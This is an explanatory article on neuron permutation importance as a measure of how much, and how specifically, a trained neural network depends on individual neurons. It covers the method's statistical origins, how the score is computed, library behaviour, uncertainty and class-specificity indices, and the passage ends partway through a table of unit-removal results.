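# Neuron permutation importance as a measure of neuron specificity in neural networks

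## What is neuron permutation importance, and what is it meant to tell us?

Neuron permutation importance measures how much a trained neural network depends on one of its neurons. An analyst runs the network on a set of inputs, shuffles that neuron's values among the inputs while changing nothing else, and records how much the output or the performance changes. A large change means that later stages of the network used the information the neuron carried about each input, while a change near zero means that the network did not need it, at least on those inputs. Measuring the change separately for each class of input (dogs, cats, lorries) also gives evidence about whether the neuron matters for one class or for all of them.

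A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small ones, each done by a neuron, or unit. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron's sum is −2.0, and a function called the sigmoid turns this into about 0.12, which is passed to the next layer. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side and pass their activations on together. In a convolutional network, the kind long common in image recognition, a small filter sweeps across the picture and produces a grid of values called a channel, and the whole channel is treated as one neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Permutation importance concerns the network after training, when the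 weights no longer change.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which that answer is correct. Loss is a finer measure of error that rises as the probability the network gives the correct class falls. Suppose that shuffling a neuron lowers the "dog" logit on a photograph of a dog from 6 to 4, while the "cat" logit stays at 1. The loss rises a little, but the answer is still "dog", so accuracy is unchanged. To interpret a claim that a neuron "matters", one therefore needs to know which quantity the analyst recorded.

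### From random forests to any model

The shuffling comes from statistics, where *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) used it to measure the importance of input variables rather than neurons. A random forest lets many decision trees vote on the answer. It predicts well, but it is hard to see which input variables its predictions depend on. Each tree learns from a random part of the data, so there are examples it has never seen. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among those unseen examples, ran them through the trees again and recorded the percentage increase in the misclassification rate.

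One of his data sets held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. A forest given only those votes had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest given the votes on all 16 issues, so in this case the score identified the variable that accounted for nearly all of the forest's accuracy.

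The results were less clear on a second data set, on diabetes, where variable 8 ranked as the second most important, after variable 2. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The full forest used variable 8, so shuffling it reduced accuracy, but the variable added little new information.

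Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which came out in a journal in 2019, freed the idea from trees. They shuffle the inputs to the model as a whole instead of the inputs to each tree, so the model can be anything that takes in variables and gives out predictions. Their name for the result is "model reliance", and they define it as a ratio:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

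Here $f$ is the model and $e_{\text{orig}}$ is its expected loss on intact data. The numerator, $e_{\text{switch}}$, is the expected loss when the variable of interest comes from another randomly drawn example and the other variables and the correct answer stay the same. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. With misclassification as the loss, Breiman's fourth vote would score about 3. Values can fall below 1, for instance when a model has learned a relationship backwards and scrambling the variable lowers its loss. One can also subtract $e_{\text{orig}}$ from $e_{\text{switch}}$ instead of dividing, and then 0 means no reliance.

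Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" deliberately, because the number describes one fitted model, and another model that predicts equally well may rely on quite different variables. They also distinguish their measure from the common practice of deleting a variable, refitting the model and comparing the two losses. That comparison involves two models, so it cannot show how much either of them relies on the variable. Similarly, if a network retrained without a given neuron performs well, that is little evidence of how much the original network used the neuron.

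A "variable" can also be more than a single column of numbers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) cuts pictures into 196 square patches and shuffles all the pixels of a patch together. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, shuffles sensors and stretches of time in recordings of brain activity. Both still shuffle the model's inputs, though.

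### Moving the shuffle inside the network

One step carries the measure to neurons. Cut the network at some layer. Everything before the cut turns an input into a list of activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$, one for each neuron in the layer. Everything after the cut, $g$, turns that list into an output. Now $g$ is itself a model, and the neurons are its input variables. Nothing in the definition of model reliance requires a variable to be a measurement of the world, so the importance of neuron $j$ can be written down directly:

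$$I_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(a_1,\dots,a'_j,\dots,a_m),\,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(a_1,\dots,a_j,\dots,a_m),\,y)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct answer, and $a'_j$ is the same neuron's activation on another input, called the donor input. The shuffle changes only which value is paired with which input, so the neuron's values keep the same average and spread.

Roxlo and Reece (2018) describe this step explicitly in *Opening the black box of neural nets*. The two physicists wanted to know how a network distinguished a hypothetical particle from the ordinary top quark, and their tool measured which input variables most influenced a given neuron. They note that the same tool can rank the neurons of an earlier hidden layer if one treats that layer's activations as the inputs. Huang and Chu (2025), in *DimGrow*, extend the idea to any component of a network, including the output of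 an intermediate layer.

The part after the cut can be a separate model instead of the rest of the original network. Nilsson, Juny Pina and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Temporal Encoders for Neuromorphic Keyword Spotting with Few Neurons*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the outputs of their neurons and measured how much worse that classifier did after a shuffle. We can call either one a "readout", meaning whatever turns a layer's activations into an output. The score depends on both the neuron and the readout, so a different readout on the same neurons could give a different ranking.

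The analogy with input variables is imperfect because all the neurons in a layer are computed from the same input, whereas a patient's age and blood pressure are separate measurements. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the values of internal components are often deterministically related, which raises problems that did not arise in the older statistical literature. Shuffling one neuron may give the readout a combination of activations that no real input could produce.

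### Responding to a class, and being needed for it

It is easy to run together three questions about a neuron. Take a network that sorts photographs.

- Selectivity: does the neuron respond to one class? (Its activation is high on dogs and near zero on everything else.)
- Importance: does the network need the neuron? (Shuffling it costs two points of accuracy over the whole test set.)
- Specificity: is the need confined to one class? (The cost is twenty points on dogs and nothing on the other nine classes.)

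Selectivity can be measured from the activations alone, but importance and specificity concern a neuron's effects, so measuring them requires an intervention. Knowing one of these properties does not determine the others. A neuron may be active only on dogs and still be dispensable, because its neighbours carry the same information. A neuron that tracks the overall brightness of a picture may be active on every image, and shuffling its activations may reduce performance on every class, which makes it important but not specific.

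The last two examples in the list could describe the same neuron. If the ten classes are equally common, losing twenty points on one class lowers overall accuracy by two points, and so does losing two points on every class. Distinguishing these cases requires the neuron's importance profile, which is its score for each class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a simple version of this profile for each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of 20 networks. It measures the drop in accuracy on each class when a unit is removed instead of shuffled. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) shows the same neurons in separate maps of activation, selectivity and the effect of removal on accuracy.

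Li and Subramani (2026) observe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a part of a network can be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, which makes it important but not specific. They studied "circuits", small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a language model's behaviour on a task, in five models and on six tasks that included addition and Boolean logic. They set all the components of a circuit to zero and measured accuracy. Their specificity gap is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average damage to that task from removing the other tasks' circuits.

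That is roughly what they found when the components were large: attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons. For most tasks, removing such a circuit hurt more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, however, removing a task's own circuit hurt it far more than removing another task's. These experiments replace many neurons with zeros at once, so they do not show what shuffling one neuron would reveal. They do show that even a well-controlled test of importance can fail to establish specificity.

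### One operation, several names

"Neuron permutation importance" is not an established term and has no single agreed definition. Nilsson and colleagues use the closest wording, in a section on the "permutation importance of neurons". Roxlo and Reece call their measure the "activation difference". This is the average size of the change in a later neuron's value, divided by that neuron's standard deviation. It doesn't use the correct answers, so a neuron could have a large activation difference without changing any classifications.

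Researchers who study language models usually call this method resample ablation, where "ablation" means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) credits the method to Chan and colleagues (2022). Li and Janson define the replacement as the value that the component takes on an independently drawn input, which is the donor input. Resample ablation can effectively be a permutation, as in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which processed inputs in batches of 25 and rolled the activations forward along the batch so that each input received the activations of another.

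Similar names can also refer to different operations. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) includes "activation resampling", but for its image model the donor inputs were randomly generated pixels, so the replacement values need not resemble those the neuron takes on real pictures. In *Find the Lady* (2023), "neuron permutation" means changing the order of the neurons within a layer, which doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In a table of activations with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, reordering neurons rearranges whole columns, whereas permutation importance shuffles the entries within one column.

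A reader can infer little from the word "importance" about how it is measured. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) defines the importance of an ordinary neuron as the size of its outgoing weight multiplied by the size of its incoming weights, which one can compute without running the network on any input.

### What people want the answer for

Much of the interest comes from people who want to understand a network well enough to monitor it and foresee its failures. Li and Janson treat component importance as a way to narrow the search for the parts that do the relevant computation. Others want to prune a network, which means making it smaller by removing parts that contribute little. Huang and Chu do this in a recommendation system with a trainable version of the shuffle, discarding the dimensions of the internal representation that can be shuffled without harm. Someone who prunes mainly needs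 to know that a neuron's importance is low for every class the network will encounter, because a rare class may still depend on a neuron that has low importance on average.

Auditors check whether a model relies on information it should not use. Fisher and colleagues applied their measure to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They had no access to the model, so they studied a range of substitute models that reproduced its scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors. An auditor who can see inside a network can run the same kind of check on its neurons. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for the filters behind biased predictions in a facial recognition network, using a score that averages a neuron's contribution over many combinations of other neurons. They propose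 removing such filters as a quick repair.

Their own results show that a high score is not enough to choose neurons for this kind of repair. In Inception-v3, a large image classifier, removing just the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the network's accuracy. To remove one behaviour and keep the rest, an editor has to find neurons that are important only for that behaviour. Li and Subramani raise this doubt about model editing and about safety interventions that act on selected components, since an edit meant for one task will also affect other tasks if they rely on the same components.

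## How is the score computed, and how certain is it?

Pruning, auditing and editing can all start from the same short calculation. It requires a trained network, one of its layers, and $n$ labeled inputs that were not used in training.

1. Run the network on all $n$ inputs. Store the layer's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and note the average loss.
2. Choose a neuron $j$ and put the entries of its column in a random order. Every other column stays as it was, and so do the correct answers.
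3. Run the readout, which is usually the rest of the network, on the altered table and note the average loss again.
4. Put the column back, repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random orders, and average the results.
5. Subtract the loss from step 1 and move on to the next neuron.

As a formula:

$$\hat I_j=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(g(a_{i1},\dots,a_{\pi_r(i)\,j},\dots,a_{im}),\,y_i\big)\right]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(g(a_{i1},\dots,a_{im}),\,y_i\big)$$

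Here $a_{ik}$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on input $i$, $R$ is the number of shuffles, and $\pi_r(i)$ is the donor input that shuffle $r$ assigns to input $i$. The hat marks an estimate, because the true $I_j$ is an average over every input the network might receive and the analyst has only $n$ of them. On average, one input per shuffle keeps its own value, which matters only when $n$ is very small.

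Fresh inputs are preferable because scores from training data can be misleading. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) cites a demonstration in which some variables that were pure noise, unrelated to the answer, still came out as important when the score used training data. A network that has memorised its training examples depends on whatever it used to memorise them, so shuffling a neuron's values can raise the loss on those examples even if the neuron doesn't help on new inputs. Practice varies, however, and the version of the algorithm for a network's input variables in Varma's *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the training data.

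### Six inputs by hand

Suppose a readout computes $2h_1+h_2$ from two neurons, and $h_1$ is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 on six inputs. A shuffle of $h_1$ might reorder these values to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The values of $h_2$ stay the same, so they cancel out when we subtract the original outputs from the new ones.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_1$ after the shuffle | Change in output | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
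| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared changes add up to 8, so the mean squared output change is 8/6, or 1.33.

A different shuffle could have given a different score. The possible scores in this example are 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 4, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Their average over all shuffles is 2, which depends only on how widely $h_1$ varies and on its weight of 2. No single shuffle gives this average, and one in twenty gives 0, which makes the neuron look useless. Averaging the scores from ten shuffles reduces the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.28. Using more inputs also reduces it. With 10,000 inputs, half of them ones, the standard deviation for a single shuffle is only 0.02.

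The same shuffle also gives different scores depending on how we summarise the last two columns of the table. The mean absolute change is 4/6, or 0.67, but the plain mean is zero because −2 and +2 cancel. If the readout is just a weighted sum of activations, the plain mean is zero for every neuron and every shuffle, because reordering a column never changes its total.

### Choices that change the number

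The formula uses the loss, but an analyst can use accuracy or a logit instead. Loss is finer-grained than accuracy, but a few inputs can dominate it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, one image whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001 adds about as much as 58 images that fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A logit can change even when the probabilities stay the same, as happens if a shuffle raises the logits of all classes by 3. The difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit avoids this problem.

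One can also combine measures. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) removes neurons instead of shuffling them and averages the effect on accuracy with the effect on loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. A positive value means the neuron improves the predictions. The paper computes this for each input separately, so one can also calculate how much of the neuron's total effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. If a neuron matters equally for every input, the 10% of inputs that activate it most account for 10% of its effect. Shuffling allows the same breakdown if the analyst keeps the result for each input, not just the average.

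The score also depends on what the new output is compared with. Suppose a shuffle changes the network's answer on 200 of 10,000 images. On 100 of them a right answer becomes wrong, on 60 a wrong answer becomes right, and on 40 one wrong answer replaces another. Accuracy against the correct labels falls by 0.4 percentage points, while 2% of the network's original answers change. The first figure measures how much the neuron helps, and the second measures how much the network uses it. An analyst without labels can compute only the second. Only a score based on labels can be negative, which happens when shuffling corrects more errors than it causes.

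Subtracting the original loss gives the same ranking of neurons within one network as dividing by it, because all the neurons share the same original loss. The choice matters when the original losses differ, for instance between classes. If the loss is 0.05 on dogs and 0.50 on lorries, and a shuffle adds 0.05 to each, the differences are equal but the ratios are 2 and 1.1.

In a convolutional layer, the analyst must choose what to shuffle. Shuffling a whole channel gives each image another image's complete grid of activations for that channel. Shuffling one position at a time usually gives much smaller scores, because neighbouring positions in the same channel carry similar information and stay intact. Shuffling all positions at once, each in its own order, combines activations from many images into each grid, which also destroys the spatial pattern. The same choice arises in language models,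 where a neuron has a separate activation for each token (a word or word fragment). An analyst can move a text's whole sequence of activations to another text, or mix the activations of all tokens across all texts. Mixing removes more information, including whatever the neuron encodes about a token's position in the text.

The last choice is the readout. If the analyst fits a classifier afterwards, the score describes how that classifier uses the neurons, which may be quite different from how the network uses them.

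### Spike counts under a fitted classifier

Nilsson and colleagues provide an example of the fitted kind. They wanted a low-power system that could pick out one spoken digit from the others, and they used spiking neurons, which send brief pulses instead of continuous values. Every millisecond, the four loudest of 32 frequency bands each produced a spike on their own input channel. These spikes fed two kinds of encoder. One was a layer of 180 "time-difference" neurons, whose firing depends on the time between spikes on two channels. The other was a pair of layers, with 174 and 156 neurons, in which paired excitatory and inhibitory connections delay the response.

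For each recording, Nilsson and colleagues counted how often each neuron fired, which discards the timing of the spikes. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the training counts from all layers together. They scored each neuron by how much the classifier's test performance dropped when they shuffled that neuron's counts. The most important time-difference neurons and the most important neurons in the second delay layer scored three to four times as high as the input channels. They read this as support for the intuition that such encoders can extract useful temporal patterns.

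The accuracy figures support that reading only on the training data, where classifiers with an encoder layer reached 100%, compared with 79% to 96% for the input channels alone, depending on the digit. On the test data, the encoders did not clearly improve accuracy. Nilsson and colleagues also built small classifiers of up to ten neurons, choosing the first by its training accuracy and the rest by permutation importance. These did slightly better than single neurons, but small sets of encoder neurons did no better than small sets of input channels.

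These results are compatible because the score describes a classifier that already had all the neurons available. If that classifier puts large weights on a few encoder neurons, shuffling them lowers its performance, even if a classifier without them would have done just as well using the input channels. This is more likely here because, judging by the layer sizes, the classifier had 542 counts as inputs and only 444 training recordings, so many different sets of weights would have fitted the training data perfectly. The importance scores depend on which set the fitting method produced. It is therefore safer to read the score as how much information about a class this particular classifier used from each neuron, although Nilsson and colleagues describe it as an indication of how much each neuron encodes. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the documentation of a standard implementation,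 makes the same distinction between a variable's importance to one model and its intrinsic predictive value.

### The activation difference

The activation difference of Roxlo and Reece leaves the correct answers out. For a neuron with value $z$ that depends on a list of inputs $\mathbf{x}$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{AD}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|z(\mathbf{x}')-z(\mathbf{x})\big|}{\sigma_z}$$

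Here $\mathbf{x}'$ is the same example with its $i$-th value replaced, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and replacement values, and $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of $z$. The absolute value keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling.

In the exact definition, the replacement values come from the distribution of entry $i$ given all the other entries, so each one could occur alongside those entries. Roxlo and Reece instead treat the inputs as independent and draw from all the values that input $i$ takes in the data, as an ordinary shuffle does. This approximation can be poor when $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations of an earlier layer, because those neurons are not independent. If the other neurons fully determined neuron $i$, the only possible replacement would be the value already there, so the exact formula would give zero, but the approximation could give a large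 number.

The main network took 19 measurements of each particle collision as input and had 11 hidden layers. For one neuron in the second layer, the angle of the second lepton (an electron or muon) scored 0.41, the missing momentum 0.35 and the angle of the first lepton 0.27. The momenta of the two leptons scored 0.17 and 0.11, and the sixth input only 0.02. The score of 0.41 means that replacing the angle changed the neuron's output by 0.41 standard deviations on average. A normally distributed input that alone determined a neuron's output, through a linear relationship, would score about 1.13.

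The sharp fall in scores after the fifth input suggested that five inputs would be enough to describe the neuron. Roxlo and Reece tested this by building a crude formula from those five, which reproduced the neuron's behaviour reasonably well. This is better evidence than the ranking alone because it tests whether the low-scoring inputs can be left out. The ranking was less clear-cut for a neuron in the fifth layer. Missing momentum scored highest at 0.57, but the fifth input scored 0.10 and the sixth still scored 0.06.

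### What Captum returns

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, includes a tool for hidden neurons called LayerFeaturePermutation. The user supplies the network as a function and names a layer. Captum records that layer's activations for a batch of inputs, shuffles one neuron's values within the batch, and runs the function again with the altered activations. The tool's output depends on what the function returns.

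If the model outputs one number per input, such as the "dog" logit, Captum returns a separate score for every input and every neuron. In Captum's source code, each score is the signed difference between the original output and the shuffled output (original minus shuffled). In the six-input example, $h_1$ would get the scores 0, 2, 0, 0, −2 and 0. A user who averages them gets zero and may conclude that the neuron does nothing. To avoid this, the user has to take absolute values or squares before averaging.

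If the function returns a single number for the whole batch, such as the average loss, there is one score per neuron. The documentation of LayerFeaturePermutation in Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes the result as always having the same size as the layer's activations, but the inherited code produces just one row in this case. The score is still the original value minus the value after shuffling. The pseudocode in Captum's *Feature Permutation* applies this subtraction to the error, so an important neuron gets a negative score. Suppose the loss in the six-input example is the squared distance from the correct answers, and the original outputs are all correct. Shuffling raises the loss from 0 to 1.33, so the score is −1.33. Sorting the neurons from highest to lowest score therefore puts the most important ones at the bottom. If the function returns accuracy instead, important neurons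 get positive scores, because shuffling them lowers accuracy.

A few defaults also affect the result:

- Every scalar counts as its own neuron. A layer with 12 channels of 3 × 3 positions has 108 of them, and to score whole channels the user has to supply a mask that groups the positions. Captum then gives each of the nine positions the score of the entire channel, so adding them up would multiply it by nine.
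- Donor inputs come only from the same batch. If the data are in order of class and a batch contains nothing but dogs, each dog gets the activation of another dog, and the shuffle leaves most of the information about the class in place.
- Captum draws a new order only if the first one leaves every input exactly where it was. Of the 720 possible orders of six inputs, 36 leave the column 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 unchanged, and this check catches one of them.
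- The version for input variables can average over several shuffles, but the version for layers has no such option, so the user has to call it repeatedly.

### Cost

The calculation is simple but slow. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 10 repeats needs 40,960 partial passes over the data. If a full pass takes one minute and the layer sits halfway through the network, that comes to about 14 days. Captum's tool would need about 28 days because it reruns the whole network each time instead of reusing the earlier layers' results. Captum can process several neurons in one call, which uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

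The amount of computation depends heavily on the layer. For the last hidden layer, the readout is often a single weight matrix, so one can update each logit by adding the change in the neuron's activation times the neuron's weight for that logit. For an early layer, every shuffle requires nearly a full forward pass.

Analysts can also reduce computation by using fewer inputs or repeats. AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.feature_importance*, a tool for models of tabular data, uses a sample of 5,000 rows by default. Recording more than one measure takes almost no extra computation, because accuracy, loss and the results for each class can all be computed from the same shuffled outputs. In a different setting, *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) saves time by reusing one set of permutations for all the measures it tests.

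Huang and Chu score all the components in a single training run, instead of making thousands of passes to test them one at a time. They give each dimension of the internal representation a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and pass on $g$ times the real value plus $1-g$ times a shuffled one. Training adjusts all the gates together with the network, under a penalty that pushes them towards 0. A gate stays near 1 only if the real value reduces the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the network adapts to the shuffling while it trains, the gates don't measure how much a finished network relies on each component.

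### Shuffles, inputs and error bars

The estimate depends partly on which donors the shuffle happens to assign and which inputs happen to be in the test set. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) gives a confidence interval for each of these sources of chance. Both 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. The interval for uncertainty due to shuffling treats the average change in each complete shuffle as one result, while the interval that includes uncertainty due to the test set treats the change on each input as one result. The factor of 1.96 suits samples of 100 or more, and for ten shuffles it should be about 2.26.

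The two intervals can differ widely. Suppose shuffling a neuron raises the loss by 0.050 on average over 1,000 inputs. If this average has a standard deviation of 0.003 across ten shuffles, the interval for shuffling runs from 0.048 to 0.052. But if the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 across inputs, because the neuron matters a lot for a few and hardly at all for the rest, the interval for the inputs runs from about 0 to 0.10. More shuffles would narrow only the first interval.

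This seems to be the usual pattern. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) predicted that the choice of inputs would add more variance than the number of permutations, and its experiments on input variables clearly showed this. If the same holds for neurons, extra computing time is better used on more inputs than on more shuffles. One shuffle of 100,000 inputs takes as much computing time as ten shuffles of 10,000. An error bar based only on repeated shuffles doesn't show how the score would change with other inputs, so it is worth checking which kind of uncertainty an error bar describes.

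Accuracy is a coarse measure, which adds another difficulty. On 10,000 images, a drop of 0.1 percentage points is a net loss of 10 correct answers. If 10 images went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.16 points, and the neuron very probably helps. If 60 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the drop is the same but the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.31 points, so the neuron may not help at all. To distinguish these cases, the analyst has to compare the result for each image before and after the shuffle. If the two accuracies were treated as coming from separate sets of images, the interval for a network that is right 90% of the time would be about 0.8 points either side in both cases.

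Small errors of this kind can also put useful pixels or neurons at the bottom of a ranking. Varma ranked the 784 pixels of handwritten digit images by permutation importance, using accuracy as the measure and 10 shuffles per pixel. Networks retrained on the top tenth of the pixels reached 89.3% accuracy, and networks retrained on the bottom tenth still reached 86.7%. Varma attributes this to correlated pixels sharing their importance, but chance may have contributed too. Shuffling a pixel that is blank in every image changes nothing, so that pixel scores exactly zero and ranks above a useful pixel whose score is slightly negative by chance. A neuron that is never active also scores zero and can outrank a useful neuron in the same way.

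### Testing thousands of neurons

With thousands of neurons, some will look important by chance. If none of 4,096 neurons affected performance and the analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 205 would pass. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each neuron then needs a p-value below about 0.000012, which means an effect of about 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. This is so strict that it will miss neurons with small but real effects. A less strict approach is to limit the expected share of false findings among the selected neurons. With 300 neurons selected at a 5% false discovery rate, the analyst would expect about 15 to be false findings.

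The highest score in a large set also tends to be an overestimate, since a neuron can reach the top partly by luck. Measuring the selected neurons again on new inputs corrects for this. Nilsson and colleagues probably did not do so for their small classifiers. They computed permutation importance and reported the selected neurons' accuracy on the same test set. If they selected neurons using those scores, the accuracies are, if anything, too high, which makes the absence of a clear gain from the encoders more convincing.

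If the score is the squared change in output, testing whether it differs from zero is pointless. The score can never be negative, and permuting almost any neuron with a working connection to the next layer changes the output a little, so with enough precision nearly every neuron would count as important. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how large a change would matter.

For scores based on correct answers, a method called PIMP shows how high a score can get when there is nothing to learn. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* describes it as repeatedly shuffling the correct answers, training a model on the shuffled data, and computing the permutation importances. PIMP suits a classifier fitted to stored activations, which takes seconds to refit, but not a network's own readout, because retraining the network would produce different neurons.

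This kind of test needs many repeats because, with $R$ scrambled data sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$. Reaching the strict level for 4,096 neurons would take more than 80,000 scrambled data sets. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* points to sequential methods as a way to limit this computation. These methods apply a stopping rule after each batch of repeats and control the risk that the approximate p-value falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Most neurons would be clear cases early, so only borderline ones would need the full number of repeats.

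None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. For input variables, the *Guide* also describes how to include this variation by training the model many times on resampled data, averaging the importances, and widening the interval to allow for the overlap between the training sets. This works because a variable such as "age" is the same in every model. But neuron 17 in one training run has no particular connection to neuron 17 in the next, so neuron importances can't be averaged this way unless one first finds a way to match neurons between networks.

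## When does a high or low score mean that a neuron is specific?

A high score shows that the network relies on a neuron, but "specific" can mean two things. It can mean that the network depends on that neuron in particular, so the rest of the layer cannot make up for its loss. A high overall score is direct evidence of this if it is high compared with the scores of other neurons in the layer. "Specific" can also mean that permuting the neuron mainly harms performance on one class or task, which an overall score cannot show.

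Concentrated and spread damage can give the same overall score, as in the ten-class example earlier. With three equally common classes, drops of 30, 0 and 0 points and drops of 10, 10 and 10 points both average 10 points, although only the first neuron is specific in the second sense. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic, as are those in the other hypothetical examples below.)

The same problem arises with input variables. Hornung and Hapfelmeier (2024), in *Multi forests*, argue that ordinary permutation importance cannot distinguish variables tied to a single class from variables that only split the classes into groups. In their simulations, conventional measures ranked both kinds highly. A neuron that separates animals from vehicles would be of the second kind, and it might have a very high score without helping the network distinguish a dog from a cat.

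A very high overall score can be evidence that a neuron is not specific. If permuting a neuron makes the network misclassify every example of one class and leaves the other classes unaffected, overall accuracy falls by at most 10 points with ten equally common classes, and by at most 0.27 points with 365. A larger drop must involve several classes, so ranking neurons by the drop in overall accuracy tends to put the most specific ones below the general ones.

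Rare classes are even easier to miss. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) simulated 500 examples, with 5% in the smaller class, and calculated permutation importance separately for each class. The useful variables had much higher scores in the smaller class, but the overall scores looked like those of the larger class, because the overall score is roughly an average weighted by class size. In the same way, if permuting a neuron lowers accuracy on a 5% class by 40 points, that adds only 2 points to the overall drop.

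### Measuring how concentrated the damage is

To test the second reading, an analyst can summarise the importance profile, with its drop $d_c$ for each class $c$, in a specificity index:

$$S=\frac{d_{\max}-\bar d_{\text{rest}}}{d_{\max}+\bar d_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest drop and $\bar d_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the others. The profile 30, 0, 0 gives an index of 1, and 10, 10, 10 gives 0. The index stays between 0 and 1 as long as no drop is negative. A common selectivity index has the same form but uses activations instead of drops.

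The numerator alone is in units of accuracy. It resembles Li and Subramani's specificity gap, but that gap compares the effects of removing different circuits on one task, whereas the numerator compares the effects of disturbing one neuron on different classes. Two neurons can have the same numerator but very different indices. Drops of 90 and 85 points give an index of 0.03, while drops of 5 and 0 points give an index of 1. A report of the index should therefore include the size of the largest drop.

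Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, summarise the profile by its largest drop alone. They removed single units from image classifiers by setting each unit's weights and bias to zero. This differs from shuffling but gives the same kind of profile. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall drop.

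The bed unit's index is about 0.99, but a neuron that matters to several classes can also have a high index, because the mean accuracy drop across the other classes stays close to zero when there are 365 classes. If permuting a neuron lowered accuracy by 20 points on each of ten classes and left the rest unchanged, its index would still be 0.95.

Entropy handles this case better. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops to get shares $p_c$, and calculate

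$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if all the damage is in one class, and $2^H$ can be interpreted as the effective number of damaged classes. This number is 1 for the profile (30, 0, 0), 3 for (10, 10, 10), and 10 for the neuron that damages ten of 365 classes equally. The shares make sense only if no drop is negative. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses a different entropy, which measures how much a neuron's own output varies.

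Any such score depends on which categories the analyst compares. For example, the bed unit is specific to beds, and two of the place labels happen to depend on beds. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found specificity at the level of whole domains. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important. In six models, disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The importance profile of these neurons would look concentrated across the four domains but much more even across the tasks within one domain.

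### What the different profiles mean

The single-unit removals in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* include an example of almost every case. The network recognises handwritten digits.

| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | More than 80 points on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9; about 30 on 6 and 8; less than 10 on the rest |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mostly on the digit 1 |
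| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |
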